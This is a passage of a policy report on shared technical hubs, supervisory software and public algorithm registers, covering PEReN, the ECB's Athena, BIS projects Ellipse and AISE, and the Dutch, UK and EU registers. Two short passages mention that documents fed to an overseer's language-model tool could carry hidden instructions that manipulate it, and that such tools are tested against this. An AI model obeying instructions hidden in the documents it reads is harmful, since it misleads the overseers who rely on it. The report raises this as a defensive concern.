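In October 2025 the DRCF launched a successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, which focuses more on group discussions. The first series, on AI agents, included a webinar and two roundtables (DRCF, 2026). Companies warned that agents' actions happen much faster than they can be reviewed under existing checks. The DRCF is also working on a Digital Regulatory Library to give companies a single source of information on the rules, according to its *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*.

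Some newer projects help the regulators themselves. SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* (2026) describes shared collections of prompts, training sessions and methods for testing the regulators' own AI tools. The DRCF's 2026/27 workplan adds a Research Lab to coordinate their research (DRCF, 2026). These projects should reduce duplicate work, but they are closer to exchanging methods than to sharing engineers.

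### PEReN, a technical team for many authorities

In May 2025 PEReN's director, Nicolas Deffieux, explained to an inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, why French regulators share a team of engineers. A national consultation in 2019 had found that public bodies were poorly equipped to analyse large digital platforms. The government decided to try one team for all the regulators instead of giving each a few data scientists. Deffieux said the technical solution to the regulators' problems can be the same even though they enforce very different laws.

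A decree created PEReN in August 2020 under the joint authority of the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs. A 2021 law allows it to run experiments with publicly accessible data from platforms, provided that it notifies the platform and later destroys the data. In 2024 parliament extended these experiments to providers of AI systems. The French government's *Decree No 2025-856 of 27 August 2025* (2025) then extended the detailed rules on automated data collection to PEReN's research and to a wider range of digital services.

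The team is small, with about twenty experts around the time of its 2021 activity report, according to the Ministère de la Culture, and about thirty staff by 2025. Its programme for 2023 had almost 70 projects, three times as many as in 2021, according to PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023*. It had no budget line of its own, and a directorate of the economy ministry paid its salaries and running costs. PEReN wanted dedicated funding to secure its work, which suggests that a hub's future can be uncertain even when its work is in demand.

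PEReN's clients include the data protection authority (CNIL), the media regulator (Arcom), the consumer protection directorate (DGCCRF) and the Defender of Rights, who investigates discrimination. PEReN built a tool for Arcom that checks whether video services promote French and European works as the law requires. It built another for the DGCCRF that collects influencers' disappearing posts, which may contain misleading advertising.

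PEReN can handle so many projects because it builds reusable components. Its partners can use shared online services that collect web data, compare texts or group similar records. Partners must show they have the necessary legal powers before using the data collector. PEReN also publishes some of its code, and its public site had fifteen open code repositories by the time of the report.

In 2022 PEReN built a prototype of one of these tools for a working group of public bodies. It measured features of cookie banners, such as the size and contrast of buttons. These banners ask website visitors to accept or refuse tracking. Some use dark patterns, design tricks that steer people towards one choice, for example by making the "accept" button larger than the "refuse" button.

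The next year, CNIL asked for a version that could examine cookie banners on a large scale. PEReN automated the measurements so that CNIL could repeat them regularly on a very large number of French websites. It also added a simulated visitor, which shows how accepting or refusing cookies changes the page. CNIL's lawyers still have to judge whether a banner is illegal, but they can now compare sites and see how their designs change over time.

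ARPE, the authority for relations between work platforms and their workers, had trouble keeping track of ride-hailing and delivery companies because they register under many business categories. PEReN also wrote software that finds likely platforms from public information about mobile apps. ARPE used it to identify companies when preparing the voter lists for the May 2024 elections, in which self-employed platform workers chose the organisations that represent them. PEReN designed the software so that other authorities could adapt it to their own sectors.

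In 2023 PEReN also tested published methods for auditing commercial language models and found some much more useful than others. It concluded that auditors need special methods for models they can examine only from outside, especially when the model is part of a larger product. PEReN also built a detector of artificial faces for VIGINUM, the French service that monitors foreign digital interference. The detector was designed for the leading type of image generator, but a newer type was already spreading, so PEReN had to study whether its methods would still work. A hub therefore needs time to revisit old projects as well as handle new requests.

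### The limits of a team without legal powers

PEReN can measure a platform's behaviour, but it cannot investigate a company on its own authority. Deffieux told the Assemblée nationale about an experiment in which PEReN programmed smartphones to imitate a TikTok user interested in one subject. The team measured how quickly the recommendations adapted to that interest, and then to a change of interest. However, it couldn't create fake teenage accounts to see what TikTok shows young people, because PEReN, unlike DGCCRF investigators, may not use assumed identities. It also needs a mandate from an authority with the right powers before it can reverse-engineer an app's code.

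Companies can also become suspicious of a team that works for many authorities. In April 2024, for a project on hate speech, PEReN asked TikTok for the data access that TikTok offers researchers. TikTok wanted proof that PEReN would not share the access with other parts of the government, a demand that a university team would not have faced. More than a year later, TikTok was still asking questions and had not granted access.

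One remedy is to have the hub's experts work on an authority's own investigations. Under an agreement announced by the Autorité de la concurrence (2021), the French competition authority can appoint PEReN staff as external rapporteurs, the officials who examine its cases. It can also ask PEReN to analyse data, source code or algorithms. This comes much closer to giving a regulator the technical expertise it lacks than the DRCF's advice to companies did.

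### Hubs elsewhere

The European Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in 2023. The centre belongs to the Commission, which enforces EU law on the largest platforms, so it is more like an in-house laboratory than a hub for several independent regulators. PEReN shared its TikTok findings with the Commission when the centre opened, and the two later helped organise a competition to build open tools for studying platforms' algorithms. PEReN also helps the Commission develop methods of proof that will stand up in legal disputes.

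Germany has planned a competence centre for AI at the Bundesnetzagentur, its network regulator. Placing a shared expert team inside an existing regulator saves the cost of a new institution, but the other authorities would need a guarantee that the host's cases don't always come first.

Australia has a looser arrangement, the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), whose four members cover competition, communications, privacy and online safety. The forum plans shared training and better systems for exchanging information in 2026–28. Its members aimed to sign a memorandum of understanding by 30 June 2026, about four years after forming the group. A forum like this is cheap and can make a hub easier to set up later, but it doesn't provide a team that a regulator can call on.

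### Staff, priorities and confidentiality

A hub can borrow staff from its member regulators or employ them permanently. Borrowed staff (secondees) know their own regulator's law and take new skills back to it. But they may leave just as they become useful, and there may be nobody left who can repair the tools they built. PEReN's permanent team has reused its software over several years. A permanent core of engineers, joined by secondees for particular cases, would probably work best.

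Priorities are harder to settle. PEReN discusses needs with each partner separately, then meets with them all to explain which projects should come first. It weighs the work each project involves against its value to the partner, checks that the project is technically and legally feasible, and favours tools that others can use. Its three ministers then approve the annual programme.

That last step conflicts with what British regulators told the Alan Turing Institute, although the institute's report, according to Gilbert + Tobin, used PEReN as an example. Ministers could in principle refuse a project that might embarrass the government. French law offers some protection by requiring PEReN to work independently when it helps Arcom coordinate the enforcement of EU platform law. Having a board of regulators approve the programme and publish its reasons would be a stronger safeguard.

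An annual programme also depends on partners predicting what they will need, which is difficult when a new AI model can create an urgent problem in a week. A hub of thirty people could keep a fifth of its time, equivalent to six full-time staff, free for such cases, but the partners would have to accept fewer planned projects.

Confidentiality limits how much members can learn from each other. PEReN agrees at the start of each project who may see the results. Deffieux favours publication but said it rarely happens. *For an Effective Interregulation in the Digital Sphere* (2025), by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, proposes making it easier for authorities to obtain information from each other's investigations, and moving beyond exchanging information to joint operational work. These changes could spare companies duplicate requests, but a company may be less open with one regulator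 if it expects others to read its answer. A sensible default would be to share the code and method with every member, and to keep case data with the authority that obtained it unless the law allows wider sharing.

### Keeping experts in the member regulators

A hub could weaken its members by hiring their few experts. If six regulators have one engineer each and all six engineers move to the hub, the country has no more expertise than before, and no regulator has anyone left who can write a good request or challenge the answer. The companies that used the DRCF's pilot had trouble working out what to ask, and regulators without technical staff probably would too.

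France's competition authority avoided this problem by setting up its own digital economy unit with data scientists in September 2020, the month after PEReN's creation, while still signing the agreement to use PEReN's help. Smaller authorities may not be able to afford a whole unit, but each should keep at least one person who understands the hub's work. The hub can help train that person. For example, PEReN taught the French transport regulator to build and maintain the software that connects to its data collector, so that the regulator could itself compare the routes suggested by different travel apps.

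## Writing supervisory software together

Banking supervisors often write software with each other, unlike PEReN, which writes it for other regulators. Financial supervisors check that banks, insurers and payment companies are financially sound and obey the law. They call their software for this work supervisory technology, or suptech.

Financial supervisors have had more practice than AI overseers at developing software together. The European Central Bank (ECB) has built tools with national authorities since European banking supervision began in 2014, according to an ECB newsletter from May 2025. The first AI institutes date from 2023. Even so, financial supervisors often struggle to turn a prototype into a tool their staff use every day.

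### What financial supervisors automate

Most suptech collects data, analyses it or keeps track of supervisors' work. *High expectation but low integration* (Chiu and Prenio, 2026) uses this division in its survey of supervisory systems. For example, when a bank submits a report on its loans, one program checks the report for errors and stores it, another looks for signs of trouble, and a third records what the supervisor told the bank to fix and whether the bank did.

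Newer tools analyse documents. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) describes an authority that receives annual compliance reports from payment companies as scanned pages, slides or tables. The authority built a tool that extracts the text and uses a language model to summarise it and grade each company's compliance, which helps supervisors choose which companies to inspect. Another authority is developing a tool that analyses the minutes of banks' board meetings and estimates how much each director dominates the discussion.

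Other tools look for unusual patterns. The Innovation Hub at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, builds prototypes. In its Project Aurora, software searched pooled, privacy-protected data for money laundering and, in the best case, detected three times more complex schemes, according to FindKnowDo.

Supervisors have good reasons to develop such tools together. A global bank reports similar loans to several authorities in different formats, so the authorities have much the same problem. According to CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, supervisors also demanded many more reports after the 2008 financial crisis, analysing them became a burden, and international bodies recommended exploring new technology.

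### Athena, a shared tool in use

The ECB and national authorities supervise banks whose files come in many languages. Athena, their shared tool for reading text, can translate and search news articles, supervisory assessments and banks' own documents. According to Central Banking's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, the ECB intended Athena to serve more than 1,000 supervisors and handle more than 5 million documents. An inspector at a bank can get a searchable English version of a credit file written in the local language, and a supervisor comparing many banks can check whether colleagues have applied the same standards to all of them.

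Supervisors and IT specialists from the ECB and the national authorities build such tools in mixed teams. According to ECB slides, national experts join remotely for 6 to 12 months, so an authority can contribute without sending anyone to Frankfurt. Finadium's *ECB unveils suptech strategy for SSM digitalization* describes other shared tools, including one that reads thousands of applications from people who want to run banks and a single store of banking data open to all European banking supervisors.

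The ECB's Elizabeth McCaul said that 14 applications and platforms developed over three years served more than 3,500 users across the ECB and national supervisors, according to PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors*. This is good evidence that jointly built tools can reach many supervisors, but it doesn't show how often supervisors use the tools or whether the tools help them find more problems at banks. The slides also describe roadshows, training and "SupTech champions" to increase the use of existing tools, so some were probably underused.

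### Ellipse, a prototype that others could copy

The BIS Innovation Hub and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) started Project Ellipse in January 2021 because banks' regular reports reach supervisors too late and in too little detail. Their partners included the Bank of England, a derivatives trade association, and the companies Financial Network Analytics (FNA) and Accenture. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Ellipse* (2022) describes the work in two phases.

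The first phase tested whether Britain and Singapore could describe home loans in the same way. The team found that both countries' reports covered the loan, the borrower and the property. It agreed on definitions for each, wrote them in a form computers can read, and generated a British and a Singaporean report from one fictional 25-year mortgage. This showed that the idea was feasible, but the team had excluded requirements specific to one country, which might well be the hardest part of a real project.

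In the second phase, from September 2021, the team spent six months building a platform that links banks' large loans to the news. The loans were synthetic (artificial data with statistical properties similar to those of real loans), but the news and company data were real. The platform works as follows:

1. It searches news articles for phrases that suggest a company may fail.
2. It works out which company the article is about, for instance by telling Apple from an apple.
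3. It finds the banks that have lent to that company and alerts the supervisor. A red alert means that several news sources have mentioned the risk.
4. It estimates how much capital each bank would lose if the company failed.

The formula for the last step is:

- Loss = the larger of zero and (share of the loan lost × size of the loan − collateral)

Suppose a bank has lent a company €200 million and would lose 60 per cent of it before counting €90 million of collateral. The loss is 0.6 × 200 − 90 = €30 million. If the bank has €1,000 million of capital and €10,000 million of risk-weighted assets, its capital ratio falls from 10 to 9.7 per cent.

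The project's findings describe what the platform can do, but not how often its alerts are right. Because few companies fail, even a low error rate can make most alerts false. Suppose banks have lent to 10,000 companies, 20 of which will fail this year. If the platform catches 16 of them but also raises a false alarm for 2 per cent of the companies that won't fail, supervisors get about 216 alerts, and only about one in 14 is about a company that will fail. A rumour repeated by many newspapers would also turn an alert red.

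MAS was adapting the prototype for its own use by March 2022. The BIS Innovation Hub wanted authorities around the world to share it as a public good. However, unlike Inspect's open code, the prototype's code is in a private repository for authorities that join a "collaboration community" with its own licence agreement, according to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Ellipse and the Data and Knowledge Platform*. After a trial, the organisers extended the community until at least 30 June 2026.

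Hoffmann, El Dimachki and colleagues (2025), in *Gen AI in action*, report that the community had grown to 19 institutions, including the ECB. It meets online every two months and holds an annual hackathon. In June 2024, more than 50 people from 15 institutions spent three and a half days on four ideas, and all members got the code. One idea was a newsletter that picks out articles on the risks a supervisor cares about.

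BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Ellipse* page lists the project as "Concluded". There seems to be no public evidence that an authority outside Singapore uses the platform in its daily work. The project's more lasting result may be its community, whose members now know whom to ask when they start something similar.

### Newer projects with narrower aims

The BIS announced Project AISE in April 2025 as the "Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Enhancer", a planned toolkit for supervisors, according to CMS's *BIS* (2025). A year later, BIS Innovation Hub's *Project AISE* page described it as "AI Supervisory Enablement", a proof of concept to find out which technical designs are worth using.

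The hub's Toronto centre runs the project, which uses the supervision of retail payments as its example. The team compares several designs under identical conditions. Some use ordinary calculations that always give the same result from the same data, while others use a map of the links between companies or a language model with tight limits on what it may do. The team also checks whether a document can manipulate the model and whether a person can trace each answer to its evidence. All the data are synthetic. The project was still running in April 2026 and its page gives no results, but a fair comparison could save other authorities from buying a complicated system when a simple one would do.

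*Supervisory screening with large language models* (2026), from another BIS project, offers a better test of accuracy. It describes a procedure that compares banks' bond prospectuses with the rules on capital and ranks possible differences for a supervisor to examine. Investors can lose their money on these bonds in a crisis. The researchers tried the procedure on anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and Yes Bank, and it found differences that later mattered in disputes over investors' losses. These two famous cases show that the procedure can find something important in real documents, but not how often it would miss a problem or waste a supervisor's time.

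### How many tools reach daily work

Surveys suggest that most financial authorities now use some suptech. *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter 16* reports that the Cambridge SupTech Lab received answers from 139 authorities in 2024 and from 228 over three years. Starling Insights' *The State of SupTech 2024* (2025) reports that the lab found 171 authorities with at least one tool in use. Since only 139 authorities answered in 2024, that total must rely on older answers for at least 32 of them.

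The gap between rich and poor countries is harder to measure. In the same survey, adoption in advanced economies was 25 percentage points higher than elsewhere in 2023 and 14 points higher in 2024. According to newer figures from the lab, cited by CGAP, adoption is 85 per cent in advanced economies and 53 per cent elsewhere, a gap of 32 points. Poorer countries are unlikely to have narrowed the gap and fallen behind again so quickly, so the changes are probably due more to differences in which authorities answered.

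Having a tool is also very different from relying on it. In early 2025, Prenio asked authorities about generative AI, the kind that produces text:

| | Authorities |
|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 42 |
| Were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision | 32 |
| Were already using it | 12 |
| Had a generative AI tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process | 1 |

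Use has probably grown since then. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) reports that about 74 per cent of 35 institutions surveyed in 2026 used AI of some kind for supervision, compared with 24 per cent the year before. But the surveys are small, and occasional use of a chatbot to summarise a report may count the same as a tool the whole authority depends on.

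Supervisors' systems also remain poorly connected. Of the 43 authorities that answered Chiu and Prenio's survey between February and April 2026, eight had fully linked their systems for collecting data, assessing risks, checking compliance and managing work, and another 15 had linked some of them. If the systems are separate, a supervisor may miss a warning in a colleague's inbox, even with a good new tool.

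Both this survey and Prenio's went to a network of authorities that share their experience with suptech, so the results probably make supervisors in general look more advanced than they are. Neither survey reports a response rate. There also doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for the share of authorities that develop tools jointly. The Ellipse community has 19 members, equal to about a tenth of the 197 authorities with a live tool in the Cambridge lab's newer figures, but some members may only attend meetings, and other authorities take part in different projects.

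When Chiu and Prenio asked about the main obstacles to linking systems, more than 40 per cent of authorities chose poor data, old IT, and systems that can't exchange data, but in interviews officials talked more about people and suppliers. Supervisors tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, which makes them good at their jobs but slow to trust new software. Among the authorities that had no linked systems and no plans for them, none cited a lack of money as the reason, and about two thirds said their separate tools were good enough.

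### From common definitions to handover

A joint project has to start with common definitions, even for a simple word like "income". In the definitions for Ellipse, a borrower's income includes rent in Singapore but not in Britain. If someone earns 60,000 a year, receives 12,000 in rent and borrows 300,000, the loan is 5 times their income by the British definition and about 4.2 times by the Singaporean one. A supervisor who compared the two countries without knowing this would think British borrowers were taking greater risks.

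The authorities then need legal permission to use the data. Ellipse and AISE avoided much of this problem by using synthetic data, which is sensible for a prototype, but the problem returns when someone wants to use the tool on a real bank. The simplest solution is for each authority to run the same code on its own data, so only the code crosses borders. A common store like the ECB's allows more analysis but is much easier to set up among authorities that already supervise banks under a common system.

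Joint software projects also need someone to lead them. The ECB can organise the work and offer the result to every national banking supervisor in its system. The BIS Innovation Hub can bring central banks together, but each central bank decides whether to adopt a prototype. This is probably one reason the ECB's Athena has reached more supervisors than the Hub's Ellipse.

The partners should settle who owns the code before they write it. FNA contributed Ellipse's analysis of how one failure can spread from bank to bank, so another authority would want to know whether it could keep using that part without the company. Chiu and Prenio warn that authorities can come to depend on suppliers' proprietary models, and that many seem to be choosing the same supplier. They recommend systems whose parts an authority can replace one at a time. An authority can also buy only what it lacks, such as the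 technology or the expertise.

Each authority then has to adapt the tool to its own law, language and computers. Involving future users from the beginning helps, because they can spot wrong answers and are more likely to trust a tool they have tested. A clear plan may help too. Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues studied 112 authorities in 97 countries and found that those with strategies for digital change, data and suptech used about 20 more applications on average. The strategies may not have caused all of this difference, since an authority with more staff can write more plans and more software.

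A prototype is most likely to stall at handover, when the team that built it moves on and nobody has the job of fixing it. Without shared support, every authority that adopts the code has to maintain it alone. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the Ellipse community could create a central service to repair security flaws, replace outdated components and write standard documentation. They also propose a shared test environment, since some members have much better IT than others.

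### What AI overseers can copy

Banks have to send their supervisors detailed reports on a fixed schedule and usually in a fixed format. AI overseers receive little comparable data, because legal reporting duties, such as those in California's SB 53, are narrow. An AI version of Ellipse would therefore have plenty of news to search but no regular company data to connect it to.

Common definitions would be useful even before any such reports exist. Companies can change a model between tests, so overseers could start by agreeing on how to identify a version. They could then combine their records, and lawmakers would have a definition to use if they made reporting compulsory.

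Tools that read documents are the best place for AI overseers to start, because these tools work without standard reports. AI companies publish long documents about the safety of their models, and a shared tool could compare these with legal requirements, as the BIS researchers compared prospectuses with capital rules. Overseers would have an advantage over the Ellipse team because they could use real public documents from the first day. They could test the tool on past cases in which someone later discovered that a company had left out something important. They should also include documents with no known problems, to see how many false alarms the tool raises.

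Such a tool could make overseers dependent on the companies they oversee. According to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*, 69 per cent of respondents to a survey of financial firms and authorities relied on OpenAI. This is mainly a supply risk for a banking supervisor, but an AI overseer that used OpenAI's model to check OpenAI's documents would also have a conflict of interest and might reveal its questions to the company. Any company could also hide instructions to the model in a document. An AI overseer would do better to run the tool on its own computers, test it with hidden instructions before relying on it, and have staff read a sample of the documents it passes.

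## Keeping public registers that overseers can use

Overseers cannot test a system or read a company's documents about it unless they know it exists. An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems an organisation uses, with a standard description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki published early city registers in 2020, and national governments and the EU have since planned or built larger ones. One public register can serve every regulator, auditor and journalist in a country, but it is useful only if its entries are complete and true, and so far many are not.

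### One entry in the Dutch register

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register includes NiZo, a system that the national health inspectorate uses to supervise new healthcare providers. These are its main fields:

| Field | Content | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Description | New providers fill in a form, and a decision tree (a fixed series of rules) helps the inspectorate decide which of them to look at first | What the system does and whom it affects |
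| Publication category | Impactful algorithms | The inspectorate considers it important but has not listed it as high-risk AI |
| Impact assessment | A data protection impact assessment | Which document to ask for |
| Status | In use | It affects providers now |
| Last change | 16 April 2026 | How old the description is |
| Publication standard | Version 1.0 | Which set of fields the inspectorate filled in |

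Entries also cover a system's legal basis, data sources and risks, according to Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, a guide for people who help others with digital public services.

An auditor could ask the inspectorate for the decision tree and the data protection assessment, then check whether the providers the tree ranked highly had more problems. A journalist could file an information request that names NiZo, which is harder to deflect than a question about "any algorithms you use". A new provider that hears from the inspectorate could learn that software may have played a part, and ask which rule applied. But the fields above don't show whether NiZo works well, so each of these readers would still need an answer from the inspectorate.

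An entry about number-plate cameras in a pedestrian zone is more useful to most people. The camera reads the plate, an algorithm checks whether the vehicle may enter, and if it may not, the system sends a picture to enforcement staff. A driver with a permit who gets a fine would know to ask whether the list of permits was wrong.

Some register entries lack information that auditors need. For Amsterdam's shape-recognition systems, which detect objects such as waste, the impact assessment field contains only "Field not filled in". An auditor can't tell whether the city never assessed the systems or assessed them and forgot to record it. A simple fix could be to make organisations choose between "not done", "not required" and the name of the assessment.

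### Four registers compared

The UK's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that public bodies fill in for each tool. The EU plans a database of high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. It also has the Digital Services Act (DSA) Transparency Database, in which online platforms explain each decision to remove or restrict something a user posted. The DSA database records decisions rather than algorithms, but it shows what happens when companies have to report at a huge scale.

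| | Dutch register | UK records | EU high-risk database | DSA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Largely voluntary | Government policy, compulsory for central departments and some other bodies | Law, formally in force since August 2026 | Law |
| Coverage | Algorithms that public bodies use | Tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public | High-risk AI, and listed systems that their makers consider exempt | Platforms' moderation decisions |
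| Entries | 1,450 (June 2026) | 125 (April 2026) | Apparently not open yet | 630 million from eight platforms in half a year |
| Updating | Each organisation updates its own entries | Departments add records in phases | Companies and public bodies must keep their entries current | Platforms must report "without undue delay" |
| Checking | Some ministries check descriptions before publishing | A procedure for sensitive information | Authorities can ask why a company considers its system exempt | A fixed format, which still lets obvious errors through |

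The number of entries is a poor measure of coverage. More than half of the Dutch entries belong to a category called "other algorithms", and the UK's narrower rules would probably leave some of these out.

### Does a legal duty help?

The UK's experience suggests that public bodies publish more records when they are required to. The government published the standard in November 2021 and announced in February 2024 that departments would have to use it. In May 2025, Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* counted 59 records, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months, so only about six had appeared in the first two and a half years. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website. *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, by the private company Tesseract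 Academy, has since counted 136 records from 73 bodies.

The OECD post also reports that the government met its target of publishing records for the relevant tools that departments had identified by March 2025. This is progress, but a department can't publish a record of a tool it has overlooked. The duty to publish doesn't cover most of the public sector. A minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the records as best practice for bodies outside central government, including the councils and police forces that many people deal with directly. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also allows exemptions.

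The Dutch register has grown even though there is no general duty to register algorithms. It began in late 2022 with about 109 entries, had just over 250 a year later, and rose from 1,034 in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) and Tweakers' *Minister van Justitie*. Political pressure helped, as members of parliament passed several motions about the slow progress and ministries promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025, according to a letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications website.

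Voluntary registration has left large gaps. According to Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that when the country's algorithm register had about 1,000 entries, more than half of municipalities and more than three quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. Almost all the entries lacked an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights.

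Municipalities have improved since then. According to the dashboard for 5 June 2026, about 195 of the 342 municipalities (57 per cent) had published something. About 89 others, including Maastricht and Zwolle, had joined the register but published nothing. Only two of the 25 regional health services had published entries. A municipality with no entries may have no important algorithms, but it can't state this in the register, so readers can't tell whether it has none or hasn't published them yet.

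The AP wants registration to become a legal duty next. According to Security.NL's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wil verplicht algoritmeregister voor publieke sector*, it argues that this would produce more entries and better ones. The UK figures support the claim about quantity. The claim about quality is more doubtful, because an official facing a deadline can fill in a form badly, as the DSA database shows.

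### Systems that the register misses

The best direct evidence on systems missing from public registers comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit, which asked 70 government organisations in 2024 what AI they used. They reported 433 systems, but only 5 per cent were in the Dutch register, according to Tweakers' *Rekenkamer*.

That figure exaggerates the problem a little. The 433 included experiments and systems that organisations had already abandoned, and many of the rest did internal work that doesn't affect the public. The register has also grown considerably since then. But 54 per cent of the 120 systems in active use had no demonstrable risk assessment. This partly explains the missing entries, because an organisation that has never assessed a system has little to put in a register.

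Registers are particularly weak on software that public bodies buy. In October 2026, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* called bought-in algorithms a blind spot and reported that register entries were incomplete. If a supplier doesn't mention that its permit software ranks applications, the council that buys it may not know. The obvious remedy is to require suppliers to provide a draft register entry before the council signs the contract, while the council still has a reason to expect an answer.

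Organisations may also put a system in the wrong category. Only 41 entries in the Dutch register were in the high-risk AI category in June 2026. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Kabinet moet haast maken met regels voor AI, zegt waakhond AP*, the AP says some organisations seem to register high-risk AI as ordinary algorithms, which face less strict rules. Joost van der Burgt, the AP's head of AI supervision, acknowledged that this might be unintentional. The low count alone is not suspicious, since many entries describe simple fixed rules like NiZo's, but an auditor with little time could start by looking for AI among the 653 "impactful" entries.

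### Estimating how much is missing

An overseer can estimate a register's coverage without asking every organisation. The method comes from biology, where researchers catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Here is an illustrative example with invented figures:

- The register lists 300 systems.
- An independent search of government contracts finds 200 systems.
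- 60 systems appear in both lists.

Of the 200 systems in the contracts, 60 (30 per cent) are in the register. If those 200 are typical of all systems, the register covers 30 per cent of the total, which must therefore be:

- Estimated total = 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000 systems

The two lists together contain 440 different systems (300 + 200 − 60), so the estimate implies that another 560 are in neither. With a sample of 200, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent interval for coverage of about 24 to 36 per cent, or a total of roughly 820 to 1,270 systems.

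The calculation also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a system in the register is no more or less likely than any other to turn up in the contract search. This is rarely true. A large, expensive system in a big city is more likely to be in both lists, which inflates the overlap and makes the register look more complete than it is. If there are also 500 small staff-written tools that neither list could include, the true total is 1,500 and the register covers 20 per cent, but the calculation still gives 30.

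The bias can also make the register look worse than it is. If organisations mostly register the systems they built themselves and forget the ones they bought, a search of contracts will find the systems that the register misses, and the overlap will be too small. The overlap will also be too small if the overseer fails to match entries because a contract uses a product's brand name and the register describes its function. If 20 of the 200 systems were really in the register under another name, the overlap should be 80, the total 750 and the coverage 40 per cent.

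I would expect the first bias to be stronger in most countries, because obscure systems tend to escape every list.

30 per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best guess. An overseer can improve the estimate by calculating it separately for systems that were bought and systems built in-house, or by adding a third source, such as the data protection assessments that organisations keep.

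### The EU database of high-risk systems

Article 49 of the AI Act requires companies to register high-risk AI systems, such as those used in schools or to manage workers, before putting them on the market. Public bodies must also register their use of such systems, while private users may do so voluntarily. The public part of the database should be free, searchable and machine-readable, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*. Pooling registrations in one database for the whole EU would let a regulator in one country see at once that a suspicious product is also on sale in others.

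The duty to register high-risk AI systems formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But the European Union has postponed the rules defining these systems until December 2027, so for now the duty refers to a category that has no legal force. The database seems to be delayed until the second half of 2027, according to a news report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*.

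The database will have gaps even after it opens, because the high-risk rules generally won't apply to systems already on the market in December 2027 unless their makers change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The database will therefore cover new systems better than those already in use.

The 2026 amendment also shortened the entries for systems that a company considers exempt because they pose no significant risk, even though their purpose is on the high-risk list. The company must still register such a system, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons for the exemption or list the countries where the system is available. The amendment's recitals describe this as simpler and more proportionate, and national authorities can still request the company's full assessment. But the summary was one of the most useful fields for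 overseers, because the exemption rests on the company's own judgement. Without it, an authority must already suspect a problem to know which assessments to request, and journalists have much less information.

Article 49, as published on SpringLex, puts entries about law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Like the proposed database of trusted evaluation results, a register may need different levels of access, and the police have some good reasons for secrecy. But these systems can do people serious harm, so the authorities with access will have to do the checking that journalists and campaigners can't.

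### Platforms that contradict themselves

The DSA database opened in September 2023. For each moderation decision, a platform submits a statement of reasons, which includes details such as the rule the user broke and whether software made the decision. Eight social media platforms submitted 353 million statements in the first 100 days, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), which found widespread inconsistencies. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found that, a year after the launch, the database still contained errors that basic automatic checks could have caught.

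Platforms also publish summary reports on their moderation. From July 2025 the EU required them to use a common format, so researchers could compare the reports with the database by computer. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did this for the second half of 2025, using all 630 million statements from eight platforms. The two sources should give the same number of actions, but often they did not:

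| Platform and reason for acting | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, on its own initiative | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| YouTube, on its own initiative (excluding adverts) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat, after a notice about illegal content | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X, after a notice about illegal content | None | 388,095 |

Facebook's figures are fairly close, while YouTube's differ by a factor of more than 170. Nobody can tell which figure is right without comparing both with the platform's internal records. Regulators can do this. The DSA also lets approved researchers request platforms' non-public data, but Trujillo and colleagues note that researchers have faced substantial barriers in practice. Checking the figures is also harder because many platforms fail to explain how they compile their statistics, according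 to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

Late reports are another problem. X submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its typical statement arrived 31 days after the decision. TikTok's typical delay was almost 18 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat had almost no delay, which suggests that prompt reporting is feasible.

Some reported figures are implausible, and others are misleading on their own. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. It also reported that its automated moderation of users' posts was 98.9 per cent accurate, but that its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts it catches, was only 0.15 per cent. Both numbers can be true if very few posts break the rules, because software that flags almost nothing is then right about nearly every post. An overseer who saw only the accuracy figure could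 wrongly conclude that the software catches most rule-breaking posts.

A common format is therefore not enough to make reports reliable, but it did let three researchers check eight of the largest platforms. The database could also reject impossible dates and alert regulators when a platform stops reporting. These checks would cost little and benefit every user of the database.

### Paperwork or oversight

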